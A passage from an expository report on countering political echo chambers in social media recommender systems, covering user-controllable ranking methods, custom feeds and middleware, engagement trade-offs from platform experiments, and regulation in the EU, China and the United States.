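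Replacing the curation layer is even harder. According to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), third-party curation tools are difficult to build because large platforms have closed the programming interfaces that outside developers used. Browser extensions get around this only on desktop computers.

Even a well-designed switch for turning off a diversity re-ranker gives users less control than it seems to. Users who turn the re-ranker off get the base recommender's list, which they did not choose either. If the platform has retrained the base model on reactions to re-ranked lists, that list still reflects some of the re-ranker's influence.

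### Control inside the model

An in-process system can offer users more than an off switch. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles*, proposed one that alerts users when they seem to be in a bubble and then leaves the decision to them. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the survey of ideological isolation.) A user can ignore the alert or give one of four commands:

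- more of what another group likes, such as younger people
- less confinement to what people like me watch, for example people my age
- more of a category I name
- less of the category I have watched most

The obvious way to carry out the second command is to delete the user's age before scoring. This changes little, because the model has also learned a list of numbers for that particular user from their past behaviour, and those numbers already reflect the tastes of their age group. The system therefore scores each item twice, with and without the personal numbers, and mixes the results:

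$$(1-\alpha)\, f(u,i) + \alpha\, f(\hat{u},i)$$

Here $f(u,i)$ is the model's score for user $u$ and item $i$, and $\hat{u}$ is the same user described only by general features such as gender. The weight $\alpha$ multiplies the score that ignores personal history. For commands about categories, the system then adds $\beta\, r(i)$, where $r(i)$ is 2 for items in a category the user asked for, 0 for items in a category they want less of, and 1 for all other items.

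Suppose a post against the congestion charge scores 0.60 with the user's history and 0.50 without it, while a post in favour scores 0.50 and 0.52. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixed scores are 0.55 and 0.51. If the user has also asked for more posts in favour and $\beta = 0.05$, the final scores are 0.60 and 0.61, so the post in favour ranks first. The method needs no retraining, and setting both weights to 0 restores the original ranking. It still counts as in-process because it changes the scoring function and needs a running copy of the model to calculate the score without the user's history.

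Wang, Feng and colleagues tested the age command on data from a video service with 7,643 users. They measured how segregated the age groups' recommendations were, using an index that is 0 if all groups get the same items and 1 if they have none in common. Deleting users' ages lowered the index only from 0.108 to 0.105, but the full method lowered it to 0.078, and recall rose very slightly. With a second, neural model, segregation fell by a third, but the lists covered slightly fewer categories.

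They also tested the category commands on films and books. In the table, "old favourite" is the share of the top ten that belongs to the category the user had chosen most in the past.

| | Films: recall | Films: old favourite | Films: categories | Books: recall | Books: old favourite | Books: categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 0.066 | 60% | 8.7 | 0.012 | 54% | 3.0 |
| General diversity re-ranker | 0.053 | 56% | 9.5 | 0.009 | 52% | 3.2 |
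| "Less of my favourite", $\beta$ term only | 0.076 | 10% | 8.9 | 0.018 | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| "Less of my favourite", full method | 0.077 | 25% | 9.1 | 0.017 | 2% | 2.1 |
| "More of this category" | 0.210 | 35% | 8.1 | 0.033 | 0.2% | 1.0 |

Recall rises when the lists move away from the old favourite, so the commands seem to avoid the usual trade-off. However, the commands were simulated. Wang, Feng and colleagues selected users whose favourite category changed between the training and test data, and assumed that these users would ask for a change. For the last row of the table, they took the requested category from the test data. The gains therefore show how much a command helps when the user already knows what they will want next. The results would be different for users who ask for variety out of a sense of duty and then ignore it.

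The third row uses only the $\beta$ term, which an engineer can add to the finished scores of any recommender, and it does about as well as the full method. So post-processing in a separate layer is enough for commands about categories. Commands about age or gender work better with access to the model, because the personal numbers interfere with them.

The books column shows that users who named the category they wanted left one bubble but entered another. Each book has only one category, and essentially every book on their lists came from the one they named.

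### Is it paternalistic?

Both kinds of intervention face the objection that they are paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. Someone who reads only posts against a congestion charge has made a choice, and an engineer who makes the system show them the other side is replacing that choice with a different one. Wang, Feng and colleagues hold that users have a right to decide whether to reduce filter bubbles and which ones to reduce. Designers also can't assume that users will welcome the change, since the re-rankers that Stray and colleagues tested reduced polarization slightly but made users' reported experience slightly worse.

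People who want to reduce polarization are usually also concerned with how it affects people other than the user, so "paternalism" does not fully describe their interventions, which are more like noise limits than seat belt laws. This makes the aim easier to defend, but it raises the question of what entitles a company or research team to pursue a political aim by changing what other people read. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. A campaigner who thinks anger is the right response to an injustice might not trust a platform to judge which conflicts are constructive.

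The usual reply is that an engagement-ranked feed already steers people. In a speech quoted in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026), Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, said, "Platforms aren't passive." She argued that they decide what to amplify and have optimized for engagement and attachment instead of well-being. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X supports the general point, because turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political opinions. Users would therefore still be influenced by the feed if a correction were removed.

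The engagement-ranked feed is not neutral. That is a reason to object to the feed, but it doesn't make a second influence, added on top, any more legitimate. If a supermarket arranges its shelves to sell more sweets, that is no reason to let it arrange the newspapers to favour a party. Engagement ranking also follows the user's own behaviour, however crudely, while a correction for viewpoint follows an aim that someone else chose.

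The counter-reply is right about that, but it is weaker when some ranking is unavoidable. A supermarket could stop selling newspapers, whereas a feed has to put its posts in some order. Chronological order has a slant too. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, complains in The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that chronological order fills the feed with companies, brands and publishers, who post the most. Since any order a platform chooses will influence its users, it needs reasons for its choice that they could accept. Users can more easily accept a lower ranking for hostile posts if the platform tells them about it and lets them switch it off, and they can more easily accept a rule that treats both sides alike than one that promotes a side.

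The autonomy objection applies to both in-process and post-processing interventions. It concerns their aim and the lack of user consent, and a penalty in a loss function can have the same aim as a re-ranker. Calibration is perhaps the mildest case, since Steck's basic version only restores the user's own minority interests, although the record of those interests depends partly on what an earlier recommender showed.

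### Middleware and custom feeds

One way to counter echo chambers is to let users choose who ranks their feed. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed "middleware", software from independent companies or organizations that would sit between a platform and its users and determine what they see. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives some of supporters' examples: a civil rights organization might offer a feed that reflects its concerns, a trusted news source might add fact-checks, and another provider might offer a family-friendly version. Competition among providers would give users a real choice, and no single company would hold so much power over what the public reads.

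The same review lists the difficulties. Outside providers would need users' data, which would create new ways for it to leak. Someone would have to pay for the servers. Small providers may not be able to match the personalization people are used to, and users may find it tiring to choose among providers.

The first large test is on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that runs on an open protocol. Anyone has been able to publish a custom feed there since 2023. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of posts about academic papers, explains how custom feeds work. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's own server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on the list.

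A browser extension only rearranges a few dozen posts that the platform has already picked, whereas a custom feed replaces the base recommender and can draw on public posts from across the network. The feed's creator could use a joint loss, a re-ranker or just a keyword, and users can switch away from any of these with a tap. Whether a ranking is replaceable therefore depends on whether the platform lets outsiders supply one, and an in-process method can be as replaceable as a post-processing one.

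In practice, most feeds are simple. Of the 24 feed creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, 23 matched posts by keyword, some also using lists of approved accounts, and only one built a personalized recommender. Most use one of a few free tools, and only three had the expertise to build their own infrastructure. Most creators are unpaid hobbyists, and the developer of one popular tool said that donations no longer cover server costs.

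Bluesky also keeps some advantages for its own Discover feed. The feed uses data on clicks and views that outside creators couldn't see for a long time, though the company has begun to share such data. New users hear little about custom feeds, and one creator complained that the feeds tab still showed the same top feeds as two years earlier.

### Controls on the large platforms

Large platforms still control ranking but have added ways for users to adjust it. In September 2025, Instagram announced a page where users can see their inferred interests and add or remove topics, according to iPhone in Canada's *Instagram Hits 3 Billion Users, Adds TikTok-Style Feed Controls* (2025). The resulting tool, Your Algorithm, covers the main feed, the Explore page and short videos (Reels). EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* reports that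 users will also be able to ask for "moods, vibes, or content types".

These controls let users adjust the subject and tone of their feed, which can make it feel more varied without widening the range of views in it. For example, someone who adds the topic "transport policy" might still see only attacks on the congestion charge.

Instagram also offers a Following feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In December 2026, it announced that American users aged 13 to 17 would be able to make this feed their default (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). The change comes from a legal settlement. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can set the default for them, which increases the family's control over the platform but not necessarily the teenager's.

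*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a more thorough option, which personalizes a feed only from what users explicitly ask for and ignores clicks and watch time. This is an in-process change, since it alters what the model learns from. It also addresses the worry about manipulation better than a topic menu does, because an impulsive click on an infuriating headline would no longer count as a preference. The drawback is that users would have to say what they want.

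### How many people use the controls

As far as anyone can tell, most Bluesky users don't use custom feeds. Zhou and colleagues collected 88,302 of these feeds in January 2026. About 44% had no likes, and the median among the rest was three. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, and the researchers had found 33.2 million accounts, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked one. The true figure is probably nearer 2%, because in the data behind *Bluesky* (2024), 139,033 users had liked feeds 295,902 times, or about twice each. However, people can use a feed without liking it, and Bluesky doesn't publish how many do.

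There is even less evidence for the large platforms. The Next Web calls the uptake of non-personalized feeds in Europe "modest" but gives no number. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was itself looking for contractors to find out how often people use such options. The clearest figure is for a different kind of tool, an optional feature that reminds teenagers to take a break. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a study of company documents by an institute at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it.

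Companies tend to read low uptake as a lack of interest, and Mosseri has some evidence for this. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, he said that whenever Instagram tested a feed of only followed accounts, some people were happy and many forgot they were in it, but on average people used the app less and reported being less satisfied over time. He more recently put the fall in engagement at up to 50%. He has an obvious stake in this conclusion, and as The Next Web points out, he gave no figures on well-being or regret.

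The other interpretation is that people don't use options they can't easily find or keep. Users had to reselect Instagram's 2022 chronological feed each time, and in the Dutch case the personalized feed kept coming back. KGI also found that TikTok at first required its new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5%, which is a poor way to design a tool that people will use a lot.

People who rarely use the official controls may still want to steer their recommendations. Participants interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) deliberately lingered on posts to get more like them. One had watched a long video to the end and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Twelve had stopped using a platform or moved to another when the recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them, and one found that staying away for a while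 calmed the feed down. These people were trying to control their feeds, but the platform decides how to interpret the signals they used.

Better controls may have only a limited effect. *PILOT* (2025) compared three designs in a small test and found that people don't always use the controls they are offered. With the fullest design, nine of ten participants used the simple buttons on each post, but only four wrote a request in their own words.

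### More variety or less?

The most important question for echo chambers is whether people who take control of their feeds choose more diversity, and there is little evidence on it. Many tools for controlling feeds don't offer that choice. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) observes that most of them restrict or remove content, so users can't ask for what is missing.

People seem to prefer asking for more of something to asking for less when they can do both. The eight people who tried *Compass* (2026), a system that asks users within the feed whether it has understood their preferences, set fewer "Avoid" preferences than "See More" ones. They often used "Avoid" for general categories, such as memes or low-quality AI content. Some of PILOT's participants did not want their settings to determine everything they saw. One liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening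 to me", and another asked for some uncurated posts so they would keep finding new things. These samples are tiny and consist of people who volunteered to test feed controls, and none of these findings concerned politics in particular.

Wang and colleagues report in their survey of ideological isolation that user controls can make people more aware of filter bubbles and reduce extremity, but have mixed effects on the diversity of political content. Turning off algorithmic ranking doesn't reliably increase that diversity. In Meta's 2020 experiment, the chronological Facebook feed contained slightly less content from the other political side, though its users hadn't chosen that feed. On Bluesky, where people have the most freedom to choose, Zhou and colleagues found that a personalized "For You" feed became the most liked custom feed.

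Voluntary controls probably also miss many of the people designers most want to reach. Users who already suspect that their feed is one-sided may well turn on a setting for opposing views, but members of an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense have learned to regard those views as dishonest and have little reason to ask for them. If the setting is on by default, it will reach more of them, but they will not have asked for it, which brings back the complaint about paternalism. An easy way to turn it off would partly answer that complaint, but members of echo chambers may be the most likely to use it.

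## Platform incentives and legal duties

Most of these interventions need the platform's cooperation, but many people expect platforms to refuse. Their argument has three steps:

1. A platform that sells advertising earns more when its users engage more.
2. Diversifying a feed makes users engage less.
3. Therefore, a platform won't diversify its feeds unless someone forces it to.

The first step is roughly right. As ProMarket's *how toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, a platform funded by advertising needs its algorithm to pick content that keeps people there and looking at ads. But the platform also needs people to return. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish engagement, an action on one post such as a click or a reply, from retention, the decision to keep coming back.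 A post can provoke an angry reply from someone who then closes the app for the day. Over several years, a platform's revenue presumably depends more on retention than on engagement, so a test of the second step has to measure more than clicks.

### What it costs to change a feed

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed some users' feeds and recorded how much they used the platform. In an experiment with 8 million users, Kalra (2025) replaced ranked posts with random ones on a TikTok-like app in India. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with people from seven large platforms and collected the public evidence on companies' own tests.

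| Change to the feed | Effect on use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts, Indian video app | 35% less use | Kalra |
| Mostly chronological, Twitter | 38% fewer posts seen per day | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Mostly chronological, Facebook | 20% less time | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Mostly chronological, Instagram | 10% less time | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Toxic posts hidden, Facebook on desktop | 9% less time | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues |
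| Tabloid-style videos ranked lower, YouTube | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks, a gain after three months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower, Facebook | No detectable change in time | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, citing Nyhan |

The large losses come from removing the personalized ranking. A platform that adopted a joint loss function or a diversity re-ranker would still predict what people like and only adjust those predictions, so these figures provide little evidence of how much it would lose.

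Nyhan's experiment, in the last row, is the most relevant to echo chambers because it is the only one in the table that set out to reduce agreement in people's feeds. Its result contradicts the second step, at least for a moderate change, though a stronger push for opposing views might reduce engagement more. The re-rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lowered time spent on some platforms and raised it on X. Stray and colleagues conclude from this that some platforms could do better for society without losing business.

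Hiding toxic posts reduced the number of ads users saw in an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid text from the treatment group if software predicted that at least 30% of people would call it toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies. Treated users saw 2.3 fewer ads a day on Facebook (a 27% drop) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (6%). At Facebook's 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ads shown, the lost revenue is about 65 cents per Facebook user over the six weeks, which would be a large sum for a company with billions of users.

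The treatment group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day, or 22%, on related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that acts alone may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals. What the treated users wrote also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, but a platform isn't paid for this benefit to other people. A legal duty on all large platforms would reduce the loss of time to rivals, because the rivals would have to make the same change.

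Lower engagement doesn't necessarily mean users are worse off, because people can be curious about content they would rather not have seen. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing for it. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones.

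A later experiment casts doubt on the assumption that filtering helps. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some of 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so the disruption to the feed can't explain the result. Loneliness rose too, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers think the filter removed some posts from people's friends and political allies. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, which would also be post-processing.

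### Short tests and slow gains

The YouTube result in the table shows how a platform can misjudge its own interests. Ranking tabloid-style videos lower looked like a mistake after three weeks but a success after three months. Facebook had a similar experience when it gave some users a feed with fewer "quality" terms, scores that push down material such as clickbait. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

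A company that judged either change by its first month would have chosen the worse feed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks. Cunningham adds in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A platform might therefore reject a diversity re-ranker whose later benefits would have outweighed its early losses, because the test ended too soon to show them.

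Companies can also measure the engagement lost to an intervention much more easily than its benefits. A large platform can detect a 0.5% fall in watch time within weeks. Ranking changes typically shift polarization or well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which takes a very large survey to detect. Facebook staff wrote in an internal document that measures of users' sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". An engineer who proposes a re-ranker to reduce polarization may have to justify a measurable drop in watch time without being able to show that polarization fell.

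None of these quality terms measured diversity of viewpoint, so the long-term gains may not carry over to viewpoint diversity. The closest signal that platforms use is approval from people who usually disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, but that finding does not show an effect on retention. Much of the other evidence from the workshop is what participants remembered or believed about private tests.

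People who have worked at and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies don't optimize for engagement alone, because a platform has to stay pleasant to use if it is to last. At least one company has gone further and voluntarily adopted post-processing against echo chambers. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the video platform Dailymotion announced a home feed in 2023 that re-ranks videos to include some on subjects the user enjoys but with a strong or different opinion. The conclusion of the three-step argument therefore has exceptions. A smaller platform may have more to gain from standing out than a market leader does.

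### What users say they want

If engagement ranking gave people what they want, replacing it would leave them worse off, even where nobody could measure the harm. Milli and colleagues tested whether it does with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

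Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter was therefore choosing political tweets that its users said they wanted less, and a platform that changed how it ranks political posts might please its users.

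Ranking posts by what people say they want could make a feed calmer but also more of an echo chamber. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by asking readers whether they wanted to see each tweet, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

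The ranking had only three possible scores, so there were many ties, which the first version broke at random. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead, the feed had far less hostility and no extra content from the reader's own side. Each simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real platform might find more civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The study didn't measure whether people would use such a feed more or less.

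### Which kind would a platform choose?

A re-ranker usually takes fewer resources because it needs no retraining, but the saving is smaller than it looks. Every setting still needs a test on users, which takes as long for a weight in a re-ranker as for one in a loss function. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can try only a small part of the possible weights because the experiments have to be large and long.

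Re-rankers also put less of the business at risk. A platform can apply one to political posts alone, or to 1% of users, and switch it off the same day. A new term in the training loss can also change the scores of unrelated content, such as cooking videos. Facebook limited its change to political posts in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote them. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also modified ranking for political and health content. These changes adjust the weights on a model's predictions, like the weights in X's published code, so they can be classed as either in-process or post-processing.

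Critics, however, can attack a post-processing rule more easily than an in-process penalty. A rule that demotes certain political posts has a name, an owner and a list of affected accounts, and a politician can demand its removal. An in-process penalty is spread over millions of parameters, so nobody can point to the post it demoted. Platforms also have other ways to make a rule look neutral. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a company can try different survey questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial demotion.

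Separate safeguards can also create evidence against the company that builds them. To measure its safeguards against repeated exposure to harmful subjects, TikTok withheld them from about 10% of its users. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that an internal review found a 16-year-old boy in that group. He had taken his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. American senators have demanded answers from the company. Testing a retrained model would also require a comparison group, but when engineers can switch a safeguard on or off for each user, it is very easy to explain to a court that the company withheld it.

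The most serious technical worry is that changes elsewhere in the system will cancel the effect of an added layer. Suppose a rule multiplies the scores of hostile posts by 0.6. A hostile post with a score of 0.80 drops to 0.48, just below an ordinary post at 0.50. Another team then raises the weight on predicted replies to meet its engagement target, which lifts the hostile post's original score to 0.95 and the ordinary post's to 0.52. The rule reduces the hostile post's score to 0.57, so it ranks first again even though the rule has not changed. The same change can offset a penalty in the training loss, because the new weights are applied after the model. But if the platform trains on the final objective, each retraining will balance engagement against the penalty again.

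The evidence is mixed on whether platforms' feeds overcome corrections. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compared the unfiltered posts their extension received for the two groups. The posts were equally toxic, so the platforms' algorithms had not reacted to the hiding. But hiding posts from a few hundred people for six weeks would give no team at a platform a reason to change its algorithm's weights. On TikTok, the feed does seem to overcome corrections. The European Commission found that the platform's "dispersion" techniques, meant to diversify the feed, are ineffective, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), computer scientists at Northwestern University also found that users' signals change the feed only temporarily.

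### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access only to people's feeds can check whether those feeds are diverse, whichever kind of intervention produced them. This doesn't take much data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a feed with 20% opposing posts and one with 15%, at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 900 independent posts from each. The real number is higher because posts in one person's feed resemble each other, but checking diversity is still far easier than measuring a change in polarization.

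Finding out what caused the diversity is harder. With a re-ranker, the auditor can rerun the rule on the original list and check that it produces the corrected list. With a joint loss, the auditor would need the training code and a second model trained without the penalty. Without these, a company could claim credit for a penalty that has no effect.

Auditors who see only the finished feed can also draw false conclusions about the ranking. Suppose a platform shows every post whose engagement and quality scores add up to at least 1. A post with an engagement score of 0.2 then appears only if its quality score is at least 0.8, while one with an engagement score of 0.9 needs a quality score of only 0.1. Among the posts people see, high engagement therefore tends to go with low quality, even if the two are unrelated among all candidate posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem,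 which auditors can solve by getting data on posts the platform didn't show.

For some legal purposes, regulators may be able to assess a recommender system from its outputs and the platform's documents. In its TikTok investigation, the Commission analysed about 20,000 videos and obtained internal documents and data. One official told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass them.

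### The European Union

The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Four of its articles apply to different parts of a recommender system.

Article 27 applies to online platforms generally, with an exemption for small companies. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the wording, which requires platforms to set out in plain language the "main parameters" of their recommenders and any options users have to change them. Platforms must also explain why the system suggests what it does, including the most important criteria. Because this is a duty to describe the scoring and the user's choices, a platform that ranks purely by predicted clicks complies by disclosing that it does so.

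Article 38 covers only very large platforms, defined as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As the European Parliament summarizes it, they must offer a recommender option that doesn't use profiling. They can leave the default feed as it is, so the effect on echo chambers is probably small. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed. According to an internal Meta document they also cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

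Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks from the design of their recommenders. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. It does not prescribe the stage at which a platform must intervene, so a platform may meet the duty by retraining its model, changing its scores, re-ranking the output or giving users more control.

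On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Digital Services Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. According to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly under Article 34 of the Act nor took adequate measures under Article 35. Officials told journalists it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. TikTok can still contest the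 findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

TikTok already had corrections on top of its engagement-based feed, but the Commission considers them inadequate. It wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This is an in-process remedy because it would change what the model learns from or how it scores videos. If the findings stand, a platform may no longer be able to satisfy Article 35 by adding a weak re-ranker to an engagement model.

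The same remedy could backfire if regulators applied it to political content. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference removed tweets from the other side. A request for fewer opposing views gives a recommender the same kind of signal as a request for fewer depressing videos, but only the request about depressing videos reduces the harm regulators are worried about.

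Political echo chambers could also fall under Article 34, since its list of risks includes negative effects on civic discourse and elections. But the Commission would need evidence that a recommender causes such effects, and the experiments on real users have found small effects or none. A measure against one listed risk may also increase another. Hiding toxic posts, for example, might reduce hostility but harm mental health by making some users more anxious.

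In September 2026, the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. This rule would apply to scoring, but the word "solely" could make it easy to satisfy, because large platforms' ranking formulas often contain hundreds of terms besides engagement predictions.

### China

China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, which took effect in March 2022. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so it applies to training and scoring. Article 12 encourages providers to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items, both of which are post-processing. Article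 17 requires providers to let users turn off personalized recommendations and select or delete the tags the system has assigned to them. Providers that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government.

In November 2024 the same agencies began a months-long campaign against "information cocoons", the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for the narrowing that results when people hear only what they choose. They told platforms to stop pushing highly similar content and to make recommendations more varied.

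On paper, these rules come closer than any European or American law to requiring the interventions that researchers have proposed. But they don't aim for a wide range of political views. The 2022 provisions also require platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and promote them in prominent places such as front pages and trending lists. A feed that mixes sport, cooking and official news could meet a requirement for variety while containing only one political position.

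### The United States

American law makes it very hard to require platforms to diversify their recommendations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but a majority of the justices explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. A state may not interfere just because it wants a better balance of views.

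A law requiring more opposing views in people's feeds would probably fail on this reasoning, whether it demanded a penalty in training, new scores or a re-ranker, because each would change what the platform chooses to present. The platform remains free to adopt any of them on its own.

The majority expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any standards of the platform's own. A recommender that only predicts clicks might therefore have weaker protection than the same recommender with a diversity rule added, because the rule reflects a judgement about what people should see. A law that regulates only the use of behavioural data, or requires an option to turn it off, would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than a law about viewpoints. Few large feeds respond only to behaviour, though, as the quality terms at Facebook and YouTube show.

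If neither the platform nor the government acts, users can still turn to outside software, but platforms have a lot of control over that too. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, challenged this control in *Zuckerman v. Meta*. He planned a browser extension called Unfollow Everything 2.0, which would let Facebook users empty their feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages. Meta had threatened the developer of a similar earlier tool with legal action and banned him from its platforms. In 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court in California to declare that he could release the extension without being liable to Meta.

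Zuckerman relied on a part of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act that protects anyone who gives people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. The law is better known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what users post. In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, without deciding whether the law covers such a tool. Zuckerman could refile later.

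Even a victory would not have covered every third-party re-ranker. The provision is about restricting access, so it fits an extension that hides hostile posts better than one that inserts opposing views. A tool that only reorders posts is an intermediate case. The provision would also protect the developer from liability without obliging Meta to keep the extension working.

European law gives outsiders more access, but mainly for research. The DSA requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes this as a layer of scrutiny on top of risk assessments and audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such access lets researchers study what a feed contains, but it doesn't give anyone the right to re-rank it.
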